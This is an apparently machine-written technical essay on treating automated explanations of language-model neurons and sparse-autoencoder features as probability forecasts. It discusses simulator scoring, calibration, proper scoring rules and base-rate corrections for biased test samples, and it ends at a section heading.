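# Scoring feature explanations as probabilistic forecasts of unit activation

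## What a feature explanation predicts and how it is scored now

In automated interpretability, language models write short descriptions of the internal parts of other language models, such as "fires on the names of months". Researchers now produce these descriptions by the million, far more than people can check by hand, so they rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores assume that a correct description should let someone predict, from the description alone, how that part of the network will behave on new text, which makes the description a kind of forecast. Meteorologists and statisticians have spent decades studying how to grade forecasts, but interpretability researchers have so far adopted only part of what they learned.

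### Units and their activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many thousands of intermediate numbers at each one. The simplest source of these numbers is a neuron. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a neuron as a component that receives the model's internal state at one position in the text, applies its weights and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation. A *unit* is a neuron or anything else in the network that produces one number per input. A unit *fires* when its activation is above zero or some other stated threshold.

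Single neurons are hard to describe because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers get around this at least partly by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its first half multiplies the model's internal state by a large matrix and sets every negative result to zero. Its second half rebuilds the original state from the remaining numbers. The SAE is trained to rebuild the state accurately from few non-zero numbers, each of which is the activation of one *feature*. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues in *DECODE* (2026), SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and under 1% of them are active on a given input.

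The share can be far below 1%. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. In one of these SAEs, about 50 features are active on an average token, so the average feature fires on roughly one token in 2,600, or about 3,800 times in 10 million tokens. But in a sample of that size, about 30% of the features fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired.

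A chart of one feature's activations over a large body of text would therefore have a huge spike at zero and a long tail of positive values, many small and a few very large. People who want to know what a feature means usually look at the largest activations. That can mislead them. The research group EleutherAI noted in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to the pattern the feature seems to capture, and are harder to score.

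### Explain, simulate, compare

An *explanation* is a short text describing which inputs make a unit fire. Nobody knows the correct description of a learned feature, a difficulty central to the work of Kim and colleagues, but anyone can measure the feature's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scoring method based on these measurements, and most later work builds on it.

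Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI team ran 50,000 text samples through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the 20 samples that activated each neuron most. GPT-4, acting as the *explainer*, received those samples with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the *simulator*. It received the explanation and some text, without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. Finally, the team compared the predicted activations with the real ones.

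The team mostly used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations and 0 when the two have no linear relation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's code computes a single correlation over the pooled tokens of all the test passages. The test passages were often a mix of random passages and those that activated the neuron most strongly, known as top-and-random sampling, because a unit that rarely fires may not fire at all in a handful of random passages.

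The scores were low. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that just over 1,000 of them (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may have misapplied a correct one, or the neuron may do something that no short text can describe. OpenAI listed the last possibility among the method's limits.

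Simulation is still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 study of scoring pipelines, follows the same steps with a newer model. The model predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is again the Pearson correlation.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation took much more compute with SAEs, because there were hundreds of thousands of features to score. SAEs also changed what seemed worth predicting. Paulo and colleagues argue that when a feature is almost always at zero, a forecaster can capture most of the variation by correctly predicting whether it fires and guessing its average positive value when it does. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. EleutherAI had described two tests of this kind in 2024, and they have become standard.

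In *detection*, the simulator receives the explanation and a small batch of passages, and answers 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the unit and 0 for the rest. One worked example in the prompt uses an explanation about American football positions, especially the tight end. The right answer is 1 for a passage on the Patriots' tight end and 0 for a passage on month names in *The Lord of the Rings*.

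*Fuzzing* works on single tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the simulator outputs 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. If the explanation is about football, a passage about football coaches with the words "about" and "men" marked should get a 0.

The usual score for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages that the simulator accepts and the share of silent passages that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while explanations assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

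| Test | Output of the simulator | Usual score | Cost per 100,000 features (Llama 70B, 100 passages each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A number for every token | Pearson correlation | $3,600, or $18,700 if the simulator predicts token by token |
| Detection | 1 or 0 for each passage | Balanced accuracy | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 1 or 0 for each marked passage | Balanced accuracy | $676 |

The cost estimates come from Paulo and colleagues, who also measured how well the tests agree. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. For example, one feature's explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the simulator could confirm that a marked "is" was such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs appear in nearly every passage and the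 explanation left out the contexts that mattered. Another feature fires on web addresses with query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator poorly predicted which parts of the address would activate the feature.

So an explanation's accuracy depends on the prediction task, the passages it is tested on, and the simulator that makes the predictions.

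### Why an explanation is a forecast

EleutherAI's post uses a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose an explainer wrote only "fires on the word *stop*". Read literally, that explanation assigns a probability of activation close to 100% to every passage that contains "stop" and close to 0% to every other passage. In a hypothetical sample of 100 passages containing "stop", if "don't" or "won't" comes before it in only 20, the forecast is right 20 times and badly wrong 80 times.

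Explanations have often been too broad, a problem that Leo Gao was the first on the team to notice during OpenAI's 2023 project. A more cautious reader who knew this might give each of the 100 passages a 20% chance of making the feature fire, which matches how often it does. With the full explanation, the same reader could do much better by giving nearly 100% to the 20 passages where the feature fires and nearly 0% to the rest. An explanation can also be too narrow. "Fires on *stop* after *don't*" would lead the reader to give almost no chance to "won't stop", where the feature does fire.

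A detection test allows only yes-or-no answers, so the hedging reader cannot answer 20%. The reader has to say either yes or no to all 100 passages, and the results will not show that doubt.

Weather forecasting has standard terms for scoring predictions. "A 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a *probability forecast*, and the *outcome* is whether it rains. A *scoring rule* is a formula that gives the forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Lower is better, so a 70% forecast gets a small penalty if it rains and a larger one if it doesn't. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a lower penalty by announcing 100%. A *proper* scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate, because the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters state the probabilities they believe. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) defines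 proper scoring rules this way.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. They lack *resolution*, the extent to which observed frequencies differ between cases that received different forecasts.

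*Skill* compares a forecaster's penalties with those of a simple *reference forecast*. The reference is often the *base rate*, which for a unit is the share of tokens or passages on which it fires. A skill score is the share of the reference's penalty that the forecast removes, so a forecast that matches the reference scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The reader who says 20% for every "stop" passage has no resolution within those 100 passages, but has considerable skill over text in general, because most passages do not contain "stop" and the reader gives the unit almost no chance of firing on them.

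### What people want from a score

Paulo and colleagues name several uses for explanation scores. People who work with a feature want to know how far to trust its explanation, and developers want a signal for improving the explainer and its settings. The average score over many features may also show that an SAE is poor as a whole. Chen adds that papers and benchmarks rely on these scores to rank SAEs and explainers. A score that is fine for one of these uses can mislead in another.

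The easiest case is choosing between two explanations of the same unit. Both are scored on the same passages and outcomes, so the one with the lower average penalty under a proper scoring rule is the better forecast. The base rate is the same for both, so the comparison doesn't need to adjust for it.

Ranking different units is harder because raw penalties would mostly sort them by rarity. On ordinary text, almost any sensible forecast gets a tiny penalty for a unit that fires once in a million tokens, while a unit that fires on a third of all tokens is difficult to predict well. A measure can also err the other way and favor units that are often active. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE features with neurons and random directions, using passages that a language model wrote from each unit's name. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so they reached 36–66% accuracy even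 on passages written for a different unit's name, compared with 2–4% for SAE features.

Comparisons of whole SAEs have the same problem, and a low score is also ambiguous. As Kim and colleagues point out, the SAE may have learned a muddled feature, or the explainer may have described a clean one badly. Comparisons of explainers depend on which errors lower the score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which evaluates feature descriptions with several of these metrics, reports that detection and fuzzing penalize descriptions that are too narrow but not those that are slightly broad. An explainer that tends to write broad descriptions could therefore score higher without being more accurate.

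Some users care how strongly a unit fires. In an experiment with 80 synthetic features, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired each correct explanation with one that was wrong only about which inputs produce high activations and which produce medium ones. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style methods scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A method that predicted activation strength in coarse steps did so for 67.

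Some users will act on the forecast, for instance by sending a text for review when a unit is likely to fire on it, so they need the probabilities themselves to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) make this argument in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* about a related tool, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. An auditor who applies a threshold to uncalibrated confidences is in effect using the wrong threshold.

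### What interpretability already borrows from forecasting

Researchers have followed the basic practice of forecasting since 2023. They make predictions on text that the explainer did not see, then compare them with what the unit does. Baselines are also common. Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token, and Paulo and colleagues included random explanations. Chen also scores rules that ignore the explanation, some of which beat the language models by using hidden cues in the test items.

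One of the 2023 measures, *ablation scoring*, has the form of a skill score, although it grades predictions by their effect inside the model. The OpenAI team replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation. The score is one minus the ratio of the first shift to the second, so a simulator that does no better than the average gets 0. The method took a lot of compute, and the team mostly used correlation instead.

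Researchers have also begun to ask models for probabilities. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked a model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a feature of a medical search system fires on a given text. They graded the answers by Pearson correlation and by AUROC, which is the chance that a random text on which the feature fires receives a higher probability than a random text on which it doesn't. Halving every probability would change neither measure, so neither can detect poor calibration, and they left calibration for future work. The term "calibration" can be misleading because the field also uses it in other senses. Wilam's "calibrated" profiles are activation readings in a stated unit of measurement. OpenAI's 2023 method included a calibration step that rescales the simulated activations, and as Chen observes, this leaves the correlation unchanged whenever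 the fitted slope is positive.

Current scoring lacks proper scoring rules, calibration checks and skill measured against the base rate. Researchers have used these in related work. Torrielli and colleagues measured the calibration of their activation-reading models, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports both calibration error and a skill score for a statistical model of choices. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full set to explanations of neurons or SAE features. There is therefore plenty of theory about how well calibrated such explanations are and how much better they predict than the base rate, but very little direct measurement.

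## Turning an explanation into a probability forecast

An explanation such as "fires on the names of months" doesn't give a probability. To score it as a forecast, someone has to read it alongside a piece of text and estimate how likely the unit is to fire there, and two readers may give different estimates.

### The explanation and its simulator

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write the simulator as a function σ(d | h) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research lab Transluce. The function gives the activation that the simulator predicts for a text d given the description h. The forecaster is therefore the explanation and the simulator together. In the "stop" example, the cautious reader forecast better than the literal one, and the explanation did not cause that difference.

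A low score can also come from a weak simulator. Chen used 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and the explanations GPT-4 had written for them. GPT-4's simulations had a mean correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Two small open models from the Laya family scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the same explanations, no better than with shuffled ones. Someone who saw only the Laya scores might conclude that the explanations were worthless.

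In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write explanations of SAE features. As correct answers they used existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts explanations and activation data. On 1,550 held-out features, those labels had a mean correlation of 0.433 under the team's simulator, while explanations from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.451. Training may have averaged out the mistakes in individual labels, making the new explanations better. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to explanations that use their most typical phrasing. Scores from this simulator alone can't separate the two possibilities, though scores from a second simulator with different training might.

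The prompt also affects the forecast. OpenAI's simulator prompt includes the sentence "Most activations will be 0", which gives the simulator a rough base rate that is not in the explanation.

Comparisons of explanations should use the same simulator, version and prompt throughout, and report all three with the scores. The higher-scoring explanation is better for that simulator, but a claim about readers in general requires testing with at least one other simulator.

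### What to predict, and on how much text

The simplest forecast is a single probability that the unit fires. A more detailed forecast covers the activation as a whole number, usually from 0 to 10, where 10 is the unit's maximum. On that scale, the forecast consists of eleven probabilities that sum to 1. The most detailed forecast covers the raw activation and requires a probability distribution over all the values it could take.

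Detailed targets require information that many explanations lack. The explanation "fires on the names of months" does not specify whether "May" produces an activation of 3 or 30, so the simulator has to guess, and the guess affects the score. The yes-or-no target is better for someone who only needs to know when a unit fires.

A unit can fire and still be assigned level 0, because an activation at 4% of the maximum rounds to 0. Anyone who derives a firing probability from levels should therefore define firing as reaching level 1 and apply the same threshold to the real activations.

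The forecast can cover single tokens or whole windows, and token forecasts do not determine the window forecast. Suppose a simulator gives each of the 64 tokens in a window a 1% chance of activating the unit. The chance that the unit fires somewhere in the window is 47% if the tokens are independent, but it could be as low as 1% if the unit always fires on all the tokens or none, or as high as 64% if it never fires on more than one. It is therefore safer to ask the simulator for the window's probability directly. Window length also matters, because a feature that fires on one token in 2,600 fires in at most 2.5% of 64-token windows and in a smaller share of shorter ones.

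For token forecasts, the evaluator must also decide how much text to show the simulator. A language model that reads from left to right computes each activation from the current token and the earlier ones, so a simulator that also sees later text has information the unit did not. In Chen's test, hiding the later text changed one simulator's mean correlation by only about 0.002.

### Inside OpenAI's simulator

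The simulator that Bills and colleagues built in 2023 already produces a probability distribution for every token. The released code works like this:

1. It builds a prompt with instructions, a few worked examples, the explanation and the test text. Each token of the text has its own line, followed by a tab and the word "unknown" in place of the activation.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and requests no new text. Instead, it requests the 15 most likely tokens at every position of the prompt, with their log probabilities.
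3. At each position where an activation belongs, it keeps only those of the 15 tokens that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and converts their log probabilities to probabilities.
4. It divides each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. It stores the levels with their probabilities, and also computes the mean level.

One pass through the model therefore covers the whole text. A slower version sends a separate prompt for each token.

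The code then stores several scores. The one it labels as preferred is the correlation between the mean levels and the true activations, which does not use the rest of the distribution. Suppose that at one position the model gives probability 0.72 to "0", 0.04 to "9" and 0.04 to "10", and no other number is in the top 15. Dividing by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. At another position the model gives 0.04 to "0" and 0.76 to "1", which become 0.05 and 0.95. Both distributions have a mean of 0.95, so the correlation uses the same predicted value for both positions.

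| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Mean level | Chance of level 1 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Position B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 95% |

At position A, the simulator assigns most of its probability to no activation and some to a very strong activation. At position B, it assigns nearly all of its probability to a weak activation. The correlation treats these two forecasts as identical, although they would give opposite yes-or-no forecasts of whether the unit activates. Because the code keeps the distributions, someone with stored simulations can apply a proper scoring rule without running the model again.

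Some zeros in the table are artifacts. The model presumably gave level 5 some probability at position A, but the code dropped it because it fell outside the top 15 tokens. If the fifteenth token had probability 0.002, each missing level had at most that much. Restoring all eight missing levels at this maximum would raise the mean only from 0.95 to 1.02, so the omission has little effect on a correlation. But a logarithmic penalty is infinite when the outcome had a forecast probability of zero.

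If none of the 15 tokens is a number, the code returns a mean of 0, so a missing forecast looks like a confident forecast that the unit is inactive. When Chen ran the same kind of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and read the top 20 tokens, 21 of 100 sequences in a trial run had at least one position with no number. The full run read the top 100 tokens, and Chen dropped the 88 of 11,590 sequences that still had such a position instead of filling them with zeros. Chen notes that reading the model's output for the eleven number tokens directly would avoid the problem.

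Dividing by the sum also hides how much probability the numbers had originally. A position where they held 80% and one where they held 2% look equally reliable afterward, so the sum is worth storing. If the tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", the probability of "1" includes every answer that begins with 1, and the simulator will understate the strongest activations. Using levels from 0 to 9 avoids this problem.

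### Which models expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Chen did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *ThinkJev* (2026) with the Qwen3.5 models. *ThinkJev* labels the possible answers with letters and reads the probabilities of those letters, either immediately or after the model has written out some reasoning. In the second case, the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happened to write, so a careful user might average over several samples of reasoning.

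A closed model can serve as a simulator only if its provider exposes token probabilities. Choi and colleagues noted in 2024 that this requirement ruled out most proprietary models. OpenAI's method needs more access than most because it reads probabilities at positions inside the prompt, and many of the interfaces that return probabilities do so only for newly generated tokens. The slower version, which uses one prompt per token, works with these interfaces.

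OpenAI later added a simulator that works without log probabilities because, according to a comment in the code, the company's production service no longer returned them. The model reprints the text with a single activation from 0 to 10 beside each token, at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose its most likely output. If it returns the wrong number of activations, the code records zeros for the entire text. These single-value forecasts can still be used to calculate a correlation, but they contain no probabilities.

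### Training a simulator

Choi and colleagues also found prompted simulation too slow, because it needed a large model and the tabs and placeholders made the prompts long. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and a text and predict a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token, so it didn't need the placeholders.

Training had two stages because accurate descriptions were scarce. The first stage used about 2,100 neurons, with separate data for their positive and negative activations. It paired each passage with a randomly chosen description from the explainer. The team then used the resulting simulator to pick the best description for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

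Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the level that occurred, is a proper scoring rule. It is also the usual training loss for predicting one of a fixed set of tokens. If the simulator was trained with it, the simulator learned to give probabilities that match how often each level occurs. The team nevertheless ranked descriptions by Pearson correlation.

A simulator's probabilities are calibrated only for text like its training text. For each neuron and sign, the training passages were the 20 with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. A simulator trained on that mix learns that high activations are common, so its forecasts will probably be too high on ordinary text. It also learns how reliable its explainer's descriptions tend to be. If they are usually too broad, it learns to make less confident forecasts, and it may do the same when given a precise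 description from another source.

Chen trained a much smaller simulator, with 22.7 million parameters, to predict whether each token activates the feature, using binary cross-entropy loss. It reached a mean correlation of 0.526 on new features, but the same model trained without explanations reached 0.438 on the same snippets. Most of its apparent success came from regularities in how the snippets had been selected and cut.

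### Models that return a distribution

A newer option is a *decision model*, which *ThinkJev* imitates with ordinary language models. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines it as a model that takes a text, some questions and a fixed set of answers for each question, and returns a probability for each answer and no free text. By contrast, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, an ordinary language model's probabilities for the listed answers can sum to less than 1 because the rest goes to other text.

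The format suits feature explanations. *Beveridge* (2026) describes a family of open-weight decision models that can answer a yes-or-no question with the probability of "yes", or a score question with a distribution over ordered levels and its mean. The models accept up to 15 questions per request, so a 64-token window with one question per token would take five requests.

Chen used a commercial decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, as a simulator and asked it one question per token, with answers on a ten-level scale. The scoring kept only the mean level and discarded the rest of the distribution, as OpenAI's analysis did in 2023. Another problem is that the levels run from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance of the description", so the distribution describes how well a token matches the description. A unit can fire weakly on a perfect match, and its activations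 may not follow this scale at all.

Developers of these models often make calibration a training goal. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Laya was trained with rewards from proper scoring rules. Yet its forecasts for GPT-2 XL neurons were no better with the right explanation than with a shuffled one, so good training on other questions doesn't guarantee useful forecasts of unit activation. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) mentions a similar failure in clinical triage, where a decision model had a lower log penalty than a uniform guess but a higher one than a forecast based only on how common each answer was. A uniform guess is a weak baseline for a rare unit, because over eleven levels it gives a 91% chance of level 1 or higher.

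The same work cites a finding that when a model's answers to different question types disagree, its decisions are more likely to be wrong. This suggests an easy way to check explanations by asking both the yes-or-no question and the level question, then seeing whether the chance of "yes" matches the chance of level 1 or higher.

### Percentages, repeated answers and human votes

Any chat model can output a percentage, as in Bouchacourt and Brison's work on a medical search system. Rare units are the main difficulty. For a feature that fires on one token in 2,600, the right forecast on an unremarkable token is about 0.04% or less. A model that rounds to whole percentages can only answer 0%, which rules the event out, or 1%, which is 26 times too high. The prompt should specify decimals or odds such as "1 in 3,000".

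In repeated sampling, the user asks the model the same yes-or-no question many times and takes the share of "yes" answers as the probability, so the model never has to state a number. Neuronpedia already runs fuzzing at temperature 0.7, which makes answers vary, but it uses the yes-or-no verdicts to compute balanced accuracy. A temperature below 1 also makes the more likely answer even more likely. For example, a model that gives single-token answers and answers "yes" 20% of the time at temperature 1 would do so about 12% of the time at 0.7.

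The larger problem is cost. Collecting 20 answers per passage would raise the 2025 cost estimate for detection from $588 to nearly $11,800 per 100,000 features. Even then, if the true chance of "yes" is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the 20 answers contain no "yes", which would give a forecast of 0%. A user can avoid forecasts of exactly zero by mixing the observed share of "yes" answers with the base rate, but repeated sampling remains a poor way to measure small probabilities.

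People can serve as simulators too. To test explanations of neurons in vision models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked online workers whether a concept was present in an image. They compared combining the votes by average, by majority, and by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian method starts with a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each vote, taking into account the raters' error rate, which was 13% in a trial with 300 images and nine raters per image.

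With three raters and a prior of 1%, one of the two priors the team used, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 75% if all three answer "yes". If two do, it gives 6%, while the average gives 67% and the majority vote counts the concept as present. The Bayes estimate is low because two mistaken votes are more likely than the concept itself when the concept is rare. In the team's tests, Bayes' rule reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it will be overconfident about images that confuse everyone in the same way.

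The alternative prior came from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, so those forecasts combine human and machine judgment. With either prior, the result is the probability that the concept is present. This equals the neuron's probability of firing only if the neuron fires exactly when the concept is present, which is what the evaluation is meant to test.

### From levels to activations

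To forecast raw activations, the user has to convert levels into the unit's scale. If the unit's maximum is 20, each level adds 2, so the forecast at position A becomes a 90% chance of 0, a 5% chance of 18 and a 5% chance of 20. The probabilities stay the same. The maximum should come from text outside the test set, because otherwise the forecast contains information about the outcomes.

A straight line fitted to data from the unit may be more accurate, but its intercept usually moves level 0 to a value such as 0.3. For an SAE feature, the converted forecast would then give no probability to an activation of exactly 0, by far the most common outcome. The conversion should keep level 0 at 0 and apply the fitted line only to the higher levels.

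It is often clearer to separate the two parts of the forecast from the start. Let *p* be the probability that the feature fires, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that its activation is at most *x* if it does. For any *x* of zero or more, the probability that the activation is at most *x* is

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *F*(*x*).

The first term is the probability mass at zero. At position A, *p* is 0.10 and *F* gives equal chances to 18 and 20. The average activation when the feature fires is 19, so the overall mean is 0.10 × 19 = 1.9. This calculation treats level 0 as not firing, so a user who cares about very weak activations should ask separately whether the feature fires at all.

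If the explanation does not mention strength, a sensible default for *F* is the distribution of the feature's positive activations on other text. Only *p* then changes from token to token, which keeps the forecast from being more specific than the explanation.

Neurons often need different treatment. Those in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can take positive and negative values, so Choi and colleagues described each sign separately. These neurons are also rarely at exactly zero. For such a unit, the user can either forecast a continuous distribution or set a threshold and count the unit as inactive below it.

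## Choosing the passages on which to score

An evaluator must choose which windows of text to score a simulator's probabilities on, and the choice can change which of two forecasts looks better.

### Why evaluators avoid random text

Suppose a unit fires in 0.2% of windows. A random sample of 100 windows has an 82% chance of containing no firing, in which case a forecast of 0% for every window gets a perfect score. The evaluator would need about 25,000 random windows to collect 50 in which the unit fires. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, that would cost about $147,000 per 100,000 features instead of $588.

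Nearly all of that money would pay for simulator answers about windows where the feature doesn't fire. Activations are much cheaper, because a single pass through the model and its SAE gives them for every feature. An evaluator can therefore first find the windows where the feature fires, then send the simulator only a selection of windows. This is why evaluators use top-and-random sampling, which is still common. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scores detection on top-activating passages against random negatives.

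If half the test windows make this unit fire, firing is 250 times as common in the test as in ordinary text.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a financial crisis or a destructive storm, people ask who saw it coming but rarely check how often those forecasters raised false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how this can put honest forecasters at a disadvantage. Each outcome is drawn from a bell curve whose center varies from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knows the right curve, while an "extremist" uses the same curve shifted upward by 2.5, a large error. Over 10,000 cases, the average logarithmic penalty was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with a penalty of 1.88 compared with 2.30 for the perfect forecaster.

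The reversal follows from a general result. If an evaluator multiplies a proper penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome, the rule is no longer proper. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty becomes the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to 1. Leaving cases out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. For a unit that fires with probability *p*, with weight *w*₁ on firing cases and *w*₀ on silent ones, the best forecast is

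*w*₁*p* / (*w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*)).

If the test contains only firing windows, *w*₀ is zero and the best forecast is always 100%, whatever *p* is.

Top-and-random tests include too few silent windows, so they still reward exaggeration. The earlier "stop" feature, with its overly broad explanation, shows why. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 windows, the word "stop" appears in 10,000, and the feature fires in 2,000 of those. For every window with the word, the literal reader forecasts 100% and the cautious reader 20%. The table gives their expected penalties under a proper scoring rule, the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

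| Forecast | Firing windows only | Half firing, half random silent windows | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for windows with "stop", 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.004 | 0.0080 |
| 20% for windows with "stop", 0% for the rest | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2% (the base rate) for every window | 0.996 | 0.498 | 0.0020 |

The literal reader does four times worse on the whole corpus than someone who ignores the text and always forecasts the base rate, but it looks almost perfect on the half-and-half test. Only 8,000 of the 998,000 silent windows contain "stop", so a random sample of 50 silent windows includes 0.4 such windows on average, and about two times in three it includes none. EleutherAI likewise called random counterexamples a weak signal for precision, the share of predicted firings that occur.

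Lerch and colleagues found that the reversal depends on how predictable the outcome is. When the signal in their simulation was strong, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. By the same logic, top-and-random tests put an explanation at little disadvantage if it is so precise that its reader can correctly forecast close to 0% or 100% every time, but they overrate broad explanations, which are common.

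A related mistake is to select the firing windows and check whether their forecasts were high enough. In the example, the cautious reader's forecasts on firing windows average 20%, which looks far too low even though the reader is calibrated. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. Any item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, since nobody can predict sales below zero. Tichy advises grouping cases by forecast and then averaging the outcomes in each group.

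### Correcting for the base rate

When an evaluator selects windows by outcome, the odds change by a known factor, so the change can be undone. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose a simulator is calibrated on a test set where half the windows make the unit fire, and it gives one window a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9. If *t* is the share of test windows that fire and *b* is the base rate in the corpus, then

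corrected odds = test odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)].

With *b* = 0.002 and *t* = 0.5, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.002004 ÷ 1, or about 0.018, and the probability is about the same. In ordinary text, the unit would fire on roughly one in 56 windows with this forecast. The forecast is still informative, since that rate is about nine times the base rate, but someone who expected the unit to fire because of the original 90% would be wrong almost every time.

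The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a window fires given its forecast are the prior odds times the ratio of that forecast's frequency among firing windows to its frequency among silent ones. Selecting windows by outcome changes only the prior odds, so the formula holds if the simulator is calibrated on the test set and the test's firing and silent windows are random samples of all firing and all silent windows, respectively.

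Top-activating passages break the second of these conditions. Suppose a simulator forecasts 0.9 for 90% of a unit's top passages, 30% of all its firing windows and 10% of silent windows. On a test with equal numbers of top passages and random silent windows, its 0.9 forecast is calibrated. The formula converts that forecast to 1.8% for the corpus, but the unit actually fires in only 0.6% of the corpus windows that receive it, because the simulator forecasts 0.9 for ordinary firings much less often than for the strongest ones.

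The base rate also depends on the corpus. A unit that responds to Python code fires far more often in a code repository than in Wikipedia, and the silent windows differ too. The formula adjusts for the new base rate but not for the new kinds of text. Bills and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to test it.

The penalties have to be adjusted along with the forecasts. On the original test set, the unit would fire on about 90% of the windows with a corrected forecast of 1.8%, so without adjusted penalties the forecast would get a very poor score.

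### Covering the whole activation range

The simplest way to fix the firing half of the test is to sample firings of all strengths instead of only the strongest. EleutherAI's detection test draws five passages from each tenth of the activation distribution and adds 20 random passages on which the unit doesn't fire. Each tenth holds the same number of firings, so the 50 firing passages roughly represent all of them. Drawing five passages from each of ten equal-width bands on the activation scale would overrepresent strong firings, because most firings are weak and fall in the lowest bands. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses quarters instead of tenths and sets the cutoffs on different articles from those used for testing.

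This takes some storage, since the evaluator has to keep a sample of all activations and not just the highest. Scores will usually fall too, because weak activations are harder to predict. The explainer needs the same variety of examples, since EleutherAI found that explanations written from the top examples were narrow and did worse across the full range. EleutherAI also reports that Bricken and colleagues, in earlier work on SAEs, showed their explainer 49 examples from different quantiles.

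Users who don't care about weak activations should raise the threshold at which the unit counts as firing, for both forecasts and outcomes, and recompute the base rate. Weakly activating windows then stay in the test but count as silent. If the user drops them instead, the test no longer checks whether the simulator can tell a weak activation from a strong one. For forecasts of activation strength, Lerch and colleagues describe weighted rules that emphasize high values and remain proper. In their simulation, these rules ranked the perfect forecaster first again.

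A single sample may not be enough either way, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that a feature's score can change a lot from one random draw to the next.

### Weighting each case

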